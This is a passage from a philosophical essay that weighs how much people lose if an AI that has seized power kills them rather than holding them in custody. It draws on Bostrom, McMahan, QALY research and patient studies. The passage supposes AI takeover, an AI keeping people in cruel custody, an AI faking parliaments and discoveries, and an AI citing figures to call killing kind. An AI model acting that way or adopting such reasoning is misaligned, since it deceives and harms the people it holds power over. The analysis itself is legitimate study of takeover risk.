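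Matthew Hanser makes a similar objection in *Where's the Harm in Dying?* (2005). In his example, A kills B a few hours before a group of hit men would have done so. McMahan's account implies that B loses only a few hours, though B would have lost many years if A had backed out and the hit men had killed B instead. In *The Ethics of Killing*, McMahan accepts this. He argues that to get a large loss, we would have to imagine away the hit men, then the bus that would have hit B the following week, then whatever came after that, and he finds no satisfactory place to stop. He adds that killing a person is wrong mainly because it fails to respect them, not because of how much they lose. So he could condemn the first AI as strongly as anyone while holding that its poison, considered alone, deprived each victim of a few seconds.

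Philosophers have not settled the general problem. On a counterfactual account of harm, an event harms you only if you would have been better off without it. *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (LSE, 2026), which announces a paper by LSE's Adam Wingårdh, describes such accounts as dominant. They struggle whenever one cause acts just before another that would have done the same harm, and Jens Johansson and Olle Risberg argue in *The preemption problem* that all the solutions they examine fail. A popular idea, going back to Parfit, is that several events can harm someone together even if none of them does so alone. The poison and the drones would then jointly deprive each victim of decades of life. Carlson, Johansson and Risberg argue in *Plural harm* (2022) that the best-known version of this idea, by Neil Feit, is fatally flawed, and they doubt that other versions will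 do better.

### Naming custody as the alternative

All these difficulties come from asking how much difference a particular event made. We can avoid them by asking instead how much worse it is for the 30-year-old to die now than to live in custody until 80. Living until 80 means that nobody releases the poison or sends the drones, so the gap is 50 years of life however many weapons the AI had.

Broome defends this approach against both Nagel and McMahan. Often the standard of comparison is obvious. "It is a good thing you remembered the corkscrew" means that forgetting it would have been worse. But when someone asks whether it is terrible to die at 82, no standard is obvious. Dying at 82 is better than dying at 81 and worse than dying at 84, and Broome thinks there is almost nothing more to say. Thieme, in *The question-centered account of harm and benefit*, keeps a counterfactual account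 but revises it in a similar way. He argues that a situation raises particular questions about what is good for a person, and that only some of the possible acts are relevant alternatives for answering them.

McMahan's search for a single verdict conflicts with this less than it seems to, because he wanted that verdict for a limited purpose, such as judging how much to pity someone who has died. He thought decisions need other comparisons. Doctors deciding whether to prevent Mort's haemorrhage should consider the life with cancer he would have afterwards, not a life without cancer. Similarly, people who can still prevent a takeover should compare death with a free life, while those who can affect only how an AI treats humans once it has power should compare death with custody.

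Comparing death with custody doesn't establish whether the AI would ever have spared anyone, so the 50 years are a difference between two outcomes, not a prediction of what would have followed if the poison had failed. Nor does it establish which AI to blame when two were about to kill the same people. We also have to describe custody through to its end. If the AI would have spared people for a year and then killed them, the alternative to death is one more year of life. If Joe were among the victims and the AI would not have cured him, his alternative is two months. If the AI ended ageing, the alternative might be something like 1,400 years.

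### Losing power and losing life

So far, the example has assumed that a year in custody is as good as an ordinary year. Suppose instead, again purely for illustration, that it has a quality weight of 0.6, where 1 is an ordinary good year today and 0 is the neutral point. Whether 0.6 is reasonable depends on what people would lose in custody.

| What happens to the 30-year-old | Calculation | Value of the remaining life, in good years |
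| --- | --- | --- |
| Free life to 80 | 50 × 1 | 50 |
| Custody to 80 | 50 × 0.6 | 30 |
| Death now | No further years | 0 |

This person loses 20 good years by losing power and a further 30 by being killed. Compared with no takeover, they therefore lose 50 good years in a takeover that ends in their death.

A person whom the AI kills on the first day loses 20 good years through losing power, even though they never spend any time in custody, because sparing them would not have prevented that part of the loss. Someone arguing that an AI with total power should keep people alive can claim only the other 30 years as the benefit of sparing each person. Claiming all 50 would include the value of freedom that custody doesn't provide. Adding the 20 to a death already counted as 50 would give 70, which is more than the person's whole remaining life was worth.

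How the loss of 50 divides between losing power and being killed depends entirely on how good life in custody is. At a quality weight of 0.2, a person would lose 40 by losing power and only 10 more by being killed. If we assume custody is worse, more of the loss comes from the takeover and less from the killing, but the total stays the same.

### Sick Suzy and the cruel AI

If custody would be bad enough, a person may lose nothing by being killed. In one example, a woman called Sick Suzy dies of an illness, but someone had arranged to have her tortured if she survived. Compared with what would have happened had she lived, death is no loss. Deprivation accounts therefore don't count her death as bad for her, though they would have without the arrangement, and the torture never takes place.

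An AI could do the same thing to everyone. Suppose that its only alternative to killing people is to keep them in pain, and that a year of this has a quality weight of −0.4. Fifty years would then be worth −20, so death would leave the 30-year-old better off by 20 good years. If the AI cited that figure to show that killing people was kind, it would be leaving out the loss from the takeover itself. A person who goes from a free life to cruel custody loses 70 good years, and death makes up only 20 of them, so the person is still 50 worse off than if the takeover had never happened.

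It also matters why cruelty is the only alternative. If the AI could easily provide custody at 0.6 but has threatened something worse, we can still compare death with decent custody, and death is worse by 30. The threat changes what would happen if the AI didn't kill people, but the AI could still treat them decently. If the AI can't provide decent custody, perhaps because its goals rule it out, then a person who has to choose between pain and death has good reason to choose death. The −20 is the right figure for that choice, but it doesn't measure how much the AI has taken from them.

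Travis Timmerman, in *Your death might be the worst thing ever to happen to you* (2016), published in the *Canadian Journal of Philosophy*, rejects the common assumption that we should lament a death only to the extent that it is bad for the person who dies. Without that assumption, Suzy's death may be something to lament even if it is not bad for her. Timmerman suggests that each of us should have two attitudes to our own death. One depends on when we can reasonably expect to die, and the other on how much good we reasonably believe death rules out, counting all the good that is metaphysically possible. The second attitude again uses something like Nagel's unlimited goods, this time as a guide to what we may regret. On this view, Suzy has plenty to lament, and so do people facing a cruel AI, even if death is the better of the two outcomes left to them.

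Hanser would say that death harms Suzy just as much if there is a second weapon or a threat of torture. He sketches a view on which death is the loss of basic "vital powers", the capacities on which all of a person's other capacities depend, and losing them is a harm in itself. If someone trapped in a burning car begs to be shot, Hanser thinks that shooting them does them serious harm, but that sparing them an agonising death justifies it. This fits the feeling that killing people is a terrible thing to do to them even when they would have died anyway. However, the view is less useful for measuring what each person would lose, because it implies that nearly everyone suffers about the same harm in dying, however long or good the life ahead of them. Hanser does allow that a person with twenty years ahead gains more from rescue than a person with ten, so on his view the 30 good years would count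 as a benefit of being spared.

### Sparing one person or everyone

A baseline also has to specify who else survives. The natural baseline for one victim of a global killing changes as little as possible, so the AI still kills everyone except this person. That leaves the 30-year-old alone on an empty planet, with nobody to talk to, love, work with or raise a child with. If we give such a life a quality weight of 0.2, again only for illustration, 50 years of it are worth 10, compared with 30 for life in custody with everyone else.

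The difference grows with the number of victims. A thousand people like the 30-year-old lose 10,000 good years in total if we imagine sparing each of them alone and add up the results, but 30,000 if we imagine sparing them all together. The first method leaves out most of what they lost because we imagine each person living on with the other 999 dead.

Future generations may matter to the people in custody as well. Samuel Scheffler (2012), in *The Afterlife*, asks you to imagine that you will live a normal lifespan, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after your death. He conjectures that you would see weaker reasons for many of your activities, care less about how they went, and perhaps stop believing that they were worthwhile. The most vulnerable projects are those that may not succeed until far in the future and those that would benefit many people over a long time.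 Cancer research is an example of both. Custody without children would be very like another scenario Scheffler discusses, from *Children of Men*, in which humanity becomes infertile and everyone alive lives out a natural life with nobody to follow them.

In *Doomsday Needn't Be So Bad*, Timmerman accepts that such news would undermine projects meant for future people, but he thinks most people spend most of their time on projects for people who already exist. He imagines an artist, Alice, carving an ice sculpture that will be exhibited for one evening and melt by dawn. If Alice learns halfway through that humanity has become infertile, the guests at the exhibition will still enjoy the sculpture just as much, so Timmerman sees no reason for her to think it less valuable. He argues that people could also replace the projects they lost with others that were just as meaningful.

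Scheffler is mostly predicting how people would feel, and he admits that such predictions are hard to verify. Timmerman's example gives some reason to doubt that a life in custody would lose most of its value merely because no one came afterwards. But the example depends on guests seeing Alice's sculpture, and if she were the last person alive, nobody else would see it. The case for counting other living people in the baseline is therefore stronger than the case for counting future generations, though a person whose life's work was cancer research might lose a good deal from the absence of either.

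If a takeover kills everyone, the natural comparison for each death is a world where everyone lives in custody, because an AI that refrained from killing would rarely have a reason to spare exactly one person. If a takeover kills half of humanity, we should compare each victim's death with life among the survivors, and how much the victim loses may depend on who the survivors are. A parent might value custody at 0.6 with their children and much less without them.

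## Estimating how long the spared life would be

The 30-year-old's 50 remaining years in custody are an assumption. The real figure could range from a few years, if the AI later killed the people it had spared, to many centuries, if it cured ageing.

### From a yearly risk to expected years

A person's expected remaining years are the sum of their chances of still being alive in each future year. If the yearly risk of death never changes, this sum is about 1 divided by that risk, so a risk of 2% a year gives 50 years.

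In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses this rule to estimate how long people might live if AI medicine cured ageing. Healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries have a yearly risk of death of about 0.05–0.08%, mostly from accidents and other external causes. Someone whose yearly risk stayed at 0.07% would live about another 1,400 years on average. About 7% of such people would die within a century and half within 970 years, while a minority would live for several thousand years.

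The rule describes ordinary ageing badly, because the real risk of dying starts low and climbs steeply in old age. If 30-year-olds faced a constant 2% risk each year, about 13% of them would live past 130. For an ordinary lifespan, a better method is to use a life table, which lists the risk at each age, or to fix death at 80, as the running example does.

People in custody also face the risk that the AI will stop keeping them alive. It might want their land, or lose a war to a rival AI that has no use for them. If it kills everyone after exactly ten years, the 30-year-old lives ten more years. If it might kill them in any year, we have to combine that yearly chance with the other risks. The yearly chances in this table are illustrations, not estimates.

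| Yearly chance that the AI ends custody | Expected years with ordinary ageing (death at 80) | Expected years if the AI cures ageing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50 | 1,400 |
| 0.1% | 49 | 583 |
| 1% | 39 | 93 |
| 5% | 18 | 20 |

A cure for ageing adds centuries only if custody is extremely stable. If custody has a 1% chance of ending each year, the cure raises the 30-year-old's expected remaining years from 39 to 93. If the chance is 5%, the cure adds about two years.

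Nobody would know in advance the yearly chance that the AI ends custody, so the estimate has to average the expected years of life under each possible chance. Suppose the AI has cured ageing, and is equally likely to never end custody or to have a 5% chance of ending it each year. A person would live 1,400 years on average in the first case and about 20 in the second, so the expected length is 710 years. Averaging the two risks first would wrongly give 2.5% a year and an expected life of about 39 years. Because 710 years describes neither case well, it helps to report both.

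### Bostrom's choice between 40 years and 1,400

Bostrom's paper is about when launching a superintelligence would be best for people who are already alive, which is a different choice from the one between killing and custody. He starts with a simple version in which the only options are to launch now or never.

Without superintelligence, he gives the average person 40 more years, which is global life expectancy at birth (about 73) minus the median age (a little over 30), rounded. With a successful launch, the average person gets 1,400. If *x* is the probability that the launch kills everyone immediately, launching raises life expectancy when

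(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which means when *x* is below about 97.1%. Bostrom then allows for differences in the quality of life. Let *m*₀ and *m*₁ be the yearly risks of death before and after a successful launch, and *q*₀ and *q*₁ the quality of life before and after. Launching raises expected good years when

*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁) / (*q*₁ × *m*₀).

The fraction is the value of the life people already expect divided by the value of the life they would get if the launch succeeded. Bostrom calculates the threshold for a life of 1,400 years and for a gain of only 20 years.

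| Expected years after a successful launch | Same quality as now | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,400 | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 60 | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

He compares launching to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. He says that the analysis does not on its own support any particular policy, so the 97% is not his advice. In later versions of the model, people can wait while safety research reduces the risk. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, for example, the best wait is 9.4 years.

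For a comparison with custody, Bostrom's important simplification is that a failed launch immediately kills everyone. He acknowledges that a misaligned superintelligence might well leave some or all humans alive, so the tolerable chance of *misalignment* could be higher than the tolerable chance of extinction, perhaps as high as 100%. He does not estimate what the survivors' lives would be worth.

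### Adding custody to the model

The following extension is an illustration and does not come from Bostrom's paper. Suppose that half of failed launches kill everyone and the other half lead to custody, where the average person lives the usual 40 years at a quality weight of 0.5. Custody is then worth 20 good years, and a failed launch is worth 10 on average instead of 0. Launching raises expected good years when

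(1 − *x*) × 1,400 + *x* × 10 > 40,

or when *x* is below about 97.8%. Custody has moved the threshold by only 0.7 percentage points. (With the quality weight of 0.6 from the earlier examples, the threshold would be 98.0%.)

The change is small because a successful launch would give people 1,400 good years, and custody only reduces what they lose in a failure from 1,400 good years to 1,390. If a successful launch gave people only 60 years, the same custody would raise the threshold from 33.3% to 40%.

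Longer custody has a much bigger effect, for better or worse:

| What follows a failed launch | Average good years after a failure | Highest risk of failure worth taking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone dies | 0 | 97.1% |
| Half the time, custody for 40 years at 0.5 | 10 | 97.8% |
| Half the time, custody for 1,400 years at 0.5 | 350 | Any risk |
| Half the time, custody for 1,400 years at −0.4 | −280 | 81.0% |

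In the third row, even certain failure would be better than the 40 years people have now. In the last row, the AI cures ageing but keeps people in pain, and the threshold drops by 16 points. A calculation that includes only death and success leaves out both possibilities.

The 0.7 points relate to the threshold for gambling on a launch, so they don't show that custody is hardly better than death. Once a launch has failed, the 1,400 good years are gone either way, and the average person has 20 good years in custody or none.

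### Do later years count for less?

Bostrom also considers people who care less about a benefit the further away it is. At a discount rate of 3% a year, 40 expected years have a present value of about 18 years, and 1,400 expected years about 33. If quality of life stays the same, this discounting lowers the threshold for launching from 97% to 44%. The threshold is 61% at his lower rate of 1.5% and 32% at his higher rate of 5%.

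The same discounting would greatly change the comparison between death and custody. At 3%, the 30-year-old's 50 years would count as about 26, and 1,400 years of custody would count as only about 7 years more than that. Bostrom warns against using the discount rate to allow for the chance of dying before the benefits arrive, because the yearly risk of death already covers that. The only reason left to discount is pure impatience, which seems a weak reason to reduce the loss, since a year at 79 can be as good for the person living it as a year at 31. The time-relative interest account does give the later year less weight, but how much less depends on how psychologically connected the person is to their later self, rather than on how far away the year is.

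Each extra year may also add less value when a person already has many. Bostrom uses a standard formula from economics, in which the value of *x* good years is proportional to *x* raised to the power 1 − γ. When γ, the curvature, is zero, every year adds the same amount, and at higher values later years add less. His middle value for γ is 0.26, from health economics studies that put the exponent 1 − γ between about 0.65 and 0.85. With that curvature and no discounting, 1,400 years are worth about 14 times as much as 40 years, instead of 35 times, and the threshold falls from 97.1% to 92.8%.

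The curvature helps explain why few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them at once. Without it, the gamble would be fair. With a curvature of 0.26, twice the years are worth only 1.67 times as much, so a 50% chance of getting them is worth less than the remaining life people already have.

But people might also refuse the coin flip because they dislike risk, even if they think the later years would be just as good. Bostrom says his formula can represent either attitude. Someone comparing certain death with a given life in custody isn't gambling, so if the curvature reflects only a dislike of risk, we shouldn't apply it to the loss, and 1,400 years of custody are worth 28 times as much to the 30-year-old as 50 years. If the curvature reflects the value of the years themselves, they are worth about 12 times as much, though this estimate extends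 the formula to lifespans that nobody has lived.

### Tedium and the full cup

The case against very long lives usually starts with Bernard Williams's 1973 essay on the Makropulos case, in which the fictional Elina Makropulos grows tired of life after 342 years. Williams distinguished desires that matter only if we are going to be alive anyway, such as wanting food, from *categorical* desires, which give us a reason to go on living, such as wanting to raise a family or finish a book. *When Death Comes Too Late* (Hauskeller, 2021) summarises his argument that death is an evil while we still have something to live for, but that a radically extended life would eventually leave us indifferent to the world and to ourselves, and it would be better to die before then.

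Williams wrote about immortality, not a life of 1,400 years. But according to an article from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Scheffler criticizes the argument for applying just as much to a very long life as to an endless one. If Elina's boredom is typical, people would become bored in the first quarter of the life that Bostrom describes.

A. G. Gorman argues that even the best version of Williams's argument shows only that nobody has good reason to bet on enjoying immortality, though some people with unusual psychological features might enjoy it. *Immortality and Meaning* (2009) argues that neither side of the debate has firm grounds. That seems right, since nobody has lived for even a tenth of 1,400 years.

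Mosakas (2025), in *Life Extension and the Badness of Death*, is more optimistic. The bioethicist Leon Kass doubted that twenty more years would bring proportionately more pleasure, and asked whether professional tennis players would enjoy playing 25% more tennis. Mosakas replies that extra years are worth having if they contain more good than bad, even if they are less fresh than earlier ones. He adds that people space out the things they enjoy and take up new ones, and that some categorical desires may come back as circumstances change. If we are unsure, he thinks we should extend our lives and find out, because death is irreversible.

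This is a good answer to the claim that extra years would be worthless, though it leaves open how much they would be worth. The answer is also weaker for people in custody. Mosakas mentions space travel as a source of new interests, but an AI might forbid it. And people can safely find out whether they would enjoy a very long life only if they can choose to end it. Suppose, for illustration, that the AI cures ageing and the 30-year-old lives at a quality weight of 0.6 for 300 years, after which tedium lowers it to zero, the neutral point. Allowing for the chance of an earlier death, custody is worth about 162 good years, more than five times the 30 good years of custody to age 80. But if tedium lowers the weight to −0.4 and the AI doesn't let anyone die, the total is about −290, and this person would have been better off dying on the first day.

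On what Bostrom calls the *full cup* view, it is unfortunate to die before about 70, but living much longer adds little. He distinguishes this from the "fair innings" view in medical ethics, on which people deserve a chance at a normal lifespan. If living to 500 became normal, a fair innings would presumably lengthen too, but the full cup threshold would stay at about 70. On the full cup view, the 30-year-old loses about 24 good years (40 years at 0.6), whether custody would have lasted until 80 or for 1,400 years, and a 75-year-old loses almost nothing.

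Bostrom rejects the view that extra years stop being valuable at 70. He thinks it seems plausible because old age now tends to bring illness, loneliness and loss of independence, yet even so, many patients over 80 place a high value on living longer. He sees no reason for extra years to lose their value at 70 if medicine restored people to youthful health, in a much richer world and among friends who also expected to live for centuries. His argument is persuasive about age itself, but it gives less reason for optimism about life in an AI's custody, because the AI might restore people's health without providing the other conditions he describes, or might leave ageing untreated.

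### What people want from a longer life

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom counts people's well-being and mostly ignores their preferences. If you asked an average person what chance of being killed by AI in 2030 they would accept in return for living to 1,000, Häggström expects they would think the question was crazy rather than name even 1%. He also wants a solid majority of the world's population to give informed consent before anyone builds superintelligence, and criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent.

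Consent is about who may take the gamble, and people could lose just as much by dying whether or not they gave it. Their preferences bear more directly on the loss, but they might refuse to gamble because they dislike risk, doubt the promised medicine, or care about future generations. None of these reasons makes their own later years less valuable. There is a case for counting the extra centuries at less than full value only if people don't want those centuries for themselves.

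In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit made the related objection that a count of quality-adjusted years leaves out other things people care about. They want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end, and they may want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom replied that he does discuss people's concern for their families, and that AI could make the world easier to understand by explaining it better. But an AI that had seized power might have no interest in explaining it. If people understood the world less with each century under the AI's control, the later years could be worth less than the early ones even if people never got bored.

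### Giving custody the wrong lifespan

The most common error is to assume that people in custody would live as long as they would under a well-aligned AI. Bostrom's figure of 1,400 years applies after a successful launch, when a superintelligence develops medicine for people's benefit, whereas custody follows a failed one. At a quality weight of 0.6, using 1,400 years for custody makes the 30-year-old appear to lose 840 good years by being killed, compared with 30 if we use an ordinary lifespan.

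An AI that kept people alive might cure ageing. Greenblatt's argument that sparing humans would take very few of an AI's resources probably applies to curing their ageing too. But an AI could want humans to continue existing without wanting to keep each person alive. If it wanted a human population on a space station, for example, it might be content to let people die at 80 and have their children replace them.

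The 1,400-year lifespan may belong to the free life the person would have had without a takeover, rather than to life in custody. If humans would otherwise have built a well-aligned AI, the 30-year-old's free life was worth about 1,400 good years rather than the 50 assumed so far. If custody lasts an ordinary lifespan and is worth 30 good years, this person loses 1,370 good years when humanity loses power and another 30 if the AI then kills them. Mistakenly applying the longer lifespan to custody as well would change those losses to 560 and 840, so most of the loss would seem to come from the killing.

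Someone who thinks AI medicine is possible in custody can give it a probability. If there is a 10% chance of 1,400 more years and a 90% chance of living to 80, and each year in custody counts as 0.6 of a good year, the first outcome is worth 840 good years and the second 30. The weighted average is 111. About three quarters of that comes from the 10% chance, so anyone who quotes the 111 should also give the 840 and the 30.

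## Judging how good a life without power would be

The 30-year-old's 30 good years in custody come from multiplying 50 years by a quality weight of 0.6, but nothing so far supports the 0.6. With a weight of 0.9, the same person would lose 45 good years by dying, and with 0.1, only 5. If the weight is below zero, as it was with the cruel AI, death is not a loss. A small error in the weight changes the size of the loss only slightly when the weight is around 0.6, but near zero it can change whether death is a loss.

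### Where the neutral point lies

The quality weight is zero at the neutral point, where living on is neither good nor bad for the person. Researchers often ask people to rate their life satisfaction from 0 to 10, but nobody has established which rating corresponds to the neutral point. Plant and colleagues report that some researchers put it at 0, which implies that nobody has a bad life. Others seem to put it at 5. Average life satisfaction in Rwanda is around 3, so a neutral point of 5 would mean that the average Rwandan's life is not worth living. Yet 90% of Rwandans say they are happy or very happy.

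A few small surveys found levels in between. People in a British sample of 75 preferred death to life at a satisfaction level of about 2. The estimate was 0.56 among 70 people living in poverty in Ghana and Kenya, and 25 out of 100 in preliminary results from 600 people in the United States, Brazil and China.

Suppose, for illustration, that an ordinary good year today rates 7 and the 30-year-old would rate a year in custody at 4. If the neutral point is *n*, the quality weight of custody is (4 − *n*) / (7 − *n*).

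| Neutral point on the 0–10 scale | Quality weight of custody | Value of 50 years in custody, in good years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.57 | 29 |
| 0.56 | 0.53 | 27 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 20 |
| 2.5 | 0.33 | 17 |
| 5 | −0.50 | −25 |

The person's life and their rating of it are the same in every row. Based on the surveys, this person would lose between 17 and 27 good years by dying, though the samples are small and no one in them was thinking about life under an AI.

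A few philosophers would put the neutral point so high that hardly anyone is above it. David Benatar argues that even the best lives are very poor, once we count the hunger, tiredness, frustration and illness that people usually overlook. Benatar denies that this makes death good for people, but Leak (2026), in *Better Never to Have Been, Better to Cease to Be?*, argues that if he is right about the quality of life, the deprivation account implies that death benefits most people, if not everyone. On this view, an AI that killed everybody would benefit most of them, whether they were free or in custody.

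Most people say their lives are good, which counts against Benatar's premise that life is bad. He attributes these reports to optimism and lowered expectations, but he also accepts that thinking well of your life makes it better. In Leak's example, a cheerful outlook adds 30 units to a future otherwise worth −20, which makes that future worth continuing. Leak doubts that cheerfulness could make many lives worth continuing if they were as bad as Benatar says. But for anyone who thinks lives are less bad to begin with, the benefit of cheerfulness is a reason to take people's own ratings seriously.

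### Health measures that allow states worse than death

Health economists already multiply years by quality. A quality-adjusted life year (QALY) is one year in perfect health, and being dead counts as 0. A disability-adjusted life year (DALY) is one lost year of healthy life, calculated using weights from 0 for perfect health to 1 for a loss equivalent to being dead. Turner, Chua and colleagues (2026) explain in *Quality-Adjusted and Disability-Adjusted Life Years (QALYs and DALYs)* that QALY weights can be negative, whereas DALY weights can't go above 1. The DALY approach therefore treats no condition as worse than death. If we similarly set a minimum quality weight of 0, 50 years of cruel custody with a weight of −0.4 would be worth 0 instead of −20, and survival could never come out worse than being killed.

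One way to find a quality weight is to ask people how many healthy years they would accept in place of a longer time in some condition, a method called the *time trade-off*. If the 30-year-old thought 30 free years were as good as 50 years in custody, the weight of custody would be 0.6. The method also works for conditions worse than death. Schneider (2021), in *The QALY is ableist*, describes someone who is indifferent between living 5 years in perfect health and living 10 years in perfect health followed by 10 in a bad condition. The 10 bad years cancel out 5 good ones, so their weight is −0.5.

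Schneider objects that these weights usually come from members of the public imagining an illness, not from patients who have it. The older British weights rate 84 of the 243 possible health states (35%) as worse than death. The share is 2% in Zimbabwe and 60% in Singapore. But when about 45,000 people in Sweden valued their own health state, even the worst state averaged 0.34, where zero is as bad as death. Britain still uses the public's answers. *EQ-5D population norms for England* (Cheng, Li and Thakumar, 2026) applied new weights to a survey of 7,169 adults. The body that assesses treatments for the health service adopted these weights in August 2026. They go down to −0.567, and 1.2% of the adults scored below zero.

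Schneider concludes that health services should never value extra years of a patient's life below zero, but accepts that people can find their own lives worse than death. That seems right, so we shouldn't apply the same limit when we measure what someone loses by dying. The limit protects patients from other people's low opinion of their lives, but it would hide the difference between a dull life and torture if we used it to compare death with custody.

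We can't judge how good custody would be from either measure. The questionnaire behind the British weights covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. A healthy, calm person could get a perfect score even if an AI had total power over them. Whether that score leaves anything out depends on what makes a life go well.

### What powerlessness takes away

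Philosophers usually group theories of well-being into three families. *Hedonists* think that only pleasure and suffering matter. On this view, losing power harms people only if it makes them feel afraid, humiliated or bored. An AI that ended disease and drudgery could even make custody better than an ordinary life today. With a quality weight of 1.2, 50 years in custody would be worth 60 good years. The 30-year-old would then gain the equivalent of 10 good years from the takeover if the AI let them live, and would lose the equivalent of 60 if it killed them instead.

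According to *desire theories*, a life goes well when the person gets what they want, whether or not they know it. Someone who wants humans to govern themselves would have that desire frustrated in every year of custody, while someone who mainly wants to see their grandchildren grow up might lose very little. *Objective-list theories* hold that some things are good for people regardless of how they feel about them. These typically include friendship, knowledge, achievement and autonomy (being able to direct your own life). Custody could leave friendship intact but damage autonomy, and perhaps achievement too if the AI did every important job better.

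#### The experience machine

Robert Nozick's best-known objection to hedonism is the experience machine, from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). You would float in a tank with electrodes in your brain, convinced that you were writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick thought people have good reason not to plug in for life, because they want to actually do these things and be in touch with reality.

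Most forms of custody would differ from the experience machine because people's friends, children and meals would be real. But an AI could fake the parts of life that involve power. It might give people a parliament and secretly ignore its votes, or let scientists spend decades on discoveries it had already made. If nobody ever found out, a hedonist would see no loss. On the other theories, people who cared about governing themselves or discovering something new would have lost something they valued without knowing it.

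Nozick's example compares the experience machine with ordinary life, not with death. Someone could refuse to plug in and still prefer the machine to being killed. The example is therefore a reason to give a life full of fakes a weight below 1, but little reason to give it a weight of zero or less.

#### Adapted preferences

After twenty years in custody, many people might stop wanting power. On a simple desire theory, their lives would then improve even though their circumstances hadn't. Jon Elster compared this sort of change to the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes it can't reach are sour. Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum have argued that people deprived for a long time may learn to want very little, so their contentment is weak evidence that they are doing well.

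This is a fair reason to hesitate before scoring custody at 0.9 just because people say they are content, but a much weaker reason to score it below zero. Schneider considers the same worry about patients, who may underestimate how much they would gain from better health because they have lowered their expectations. But Schneider says it would be absurd to insist that a patient who thinks their life is worth living is mistaken and would be better off dead.

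#### The direction of a life

David Velleman argued in "Well-Being and Time" (1991) that the value of a life isn't the sum of how well each moment went. If one life begins in hardship and rises to success, and another begins well and declines, most people think the first is better, even when both contain equal amounts of good. Velleman thought the order matters because later events change the meaning of earlier ones. A success reached by learning from a failure redeems the failure, while a windfall of the same size does not. He therefore thought a patient could rationally accept death even with a few more good weeks or months ahead, if an earlier death made a better ending.

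A takeover would make most lives decline sharply. Simple addition gives a person who is free until 30 and then in custody until 80 a total of 60 good years, 30 from freedom and 30 from custody, compared with 30 if they die at the takeover. If the decline itself made the whole life worth, say, 5 fewer good years, this person would lose 25 good years by being killed instead of 30. For death to be no loss, the decline would have to subtract 30 good years, as much as their entire life up to the takeover was worth. That is hard to believe, especially since being killed at 30 is a poor ending too. For a small child, who has hardly any free life to decline from, the adjustment should be close to zero.

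### What was a share of power worth?

Hardly anyone alive today has much influence over the direction of civilisation. Most people have at most one vote among millions, and many live under governments they can't remove. If, for illustration, a say in collective affairs makes up 2% of the good in an ordinary person's year, then losing only that would give a year in custody a weight of 0.98, and the loss over 50 years would equal one good year. For the weight to be as low as 0.6, each year would have to lose another 0.38 from other causes, such as fear, pointless work, restrictions on daily life, or grief over humanity's future.

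Losing collective power also makes everything else people have less secure. Voters can remove a government that takes their homes, but people in custody have no defence if the AI changes its mind. This serious disadvantage mostly affects the likelihood of bad years rather than the quality of good ones. The yearly chance that the AI ends custody already reduces the expected length of life, and we can give cruel treatment its own probability. Lowering the quality of every peaceful year because something might go wrong would count the danger twice, so the danger should lower the quality of those years only through the dread people actually feel.

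Some people, such as politicians, campaigners or scientists who have built their lives around shaping the future, would lose far more than 2%. Power over your own affairs is also different from a share in humanity's collective power. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) cites a study by Ed Diener and others in which life satisfaction was associated with material prosperity, while day-to-day feelings were associated with meeting needs such as autonomy, respect, and having someone to count on in an emergency. So people in rich but tightly managed custody might report high satisfaction and still feel bad much of the time.

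For most people, then, 0.6 looks rather low if the AI keeps them comfortable and leaves their families, friendships and daily choices alone, but too high if it decides where they live, what they do all day and whom they may see.

### What patients and prisoners report

Nobody has lived in AI custody, so any evidence about its quality comes from people who have lost something else.

#### Very old patients

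In *Health values of hospitalized patients 80 years or older*, Tsevat, Dawson and colleagues (1998) used a time trade-off, asking 414 patients at four American medical centres how much of a year in their current health they would give up to spend the rest of it in excellent health. On average, patients valued a year in their current health the same as 9.7 months in excellent health, a weight of 0.81. Only 31% rated their quality of life as excellent or very good, yet 69% would give up at most one month in twelve. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Long Life Rates Over Health, Aged Say*, 41% would give up no time at all, though about a fifth of the patients were in pain at least half the time.

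A minority of patients felt very differently from the average, with about 6% preferring two weeks or less in excellent health to a whole year in their current health. Relatives and others who might have to decide for the patients often misjudged their preferences. A fifth underestimated the weight a patient gave to life in their current health by at least 0.25. A year later, the surviving patients were willing to give up slightly less time for excellent health.

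These results are a reason to doubt outsiders who assume that a restricted life is hardly worth having. Applied to 50 years of custody, a weight of 0.81 would give 40.5 good years, but there are several reasons not to use it this way. The patients had lost health, not freedom, and the people in charge of them were trying to help. The researchers left out patients in hospices and psychiatric wards, who might have given lower answers. Giving up a month of one year is also a much smaller decision than giving up about four years of 50, though the proportion is the same. The QALY assumes that people would give up the same proportion of their time however long they had left, which Turner and colleagues list as one of its disputed foundations.

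#### People who cannot move or speak

People with locked-in syndrome are fully conscious but almost completely paralysed, and many can communicate only with their eyes. Kuzma-Kozakiewicz, Andersen and colleagues (2019), in *An observational study on quality of life and preferences to sustain life*, interviewed 19 Polish patients with the syndrome caused by motor neurone disease (ALS), mostly through eye-tracking or blinks. The patients rated their lives from −5, the worst time of their lives, to +5, the best. The median rating was +1, with eleven patients giving a positive rating and eight a negative one. Seventeen said they would choose invasive ventilation again to stay alive, and two had a clinically significant wish to die sooner. Carers thought the patients were more depressed than the patients said they were.

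Zero on this scale is halfway between the best and worst times of a person's own life, which is not the neutral point. The eight negative ratings therefore don't show that eight lives were worse than death. If we treated zero as neutral, we would conclude that at least six people who showed no strong wish to die would have been better off dead.

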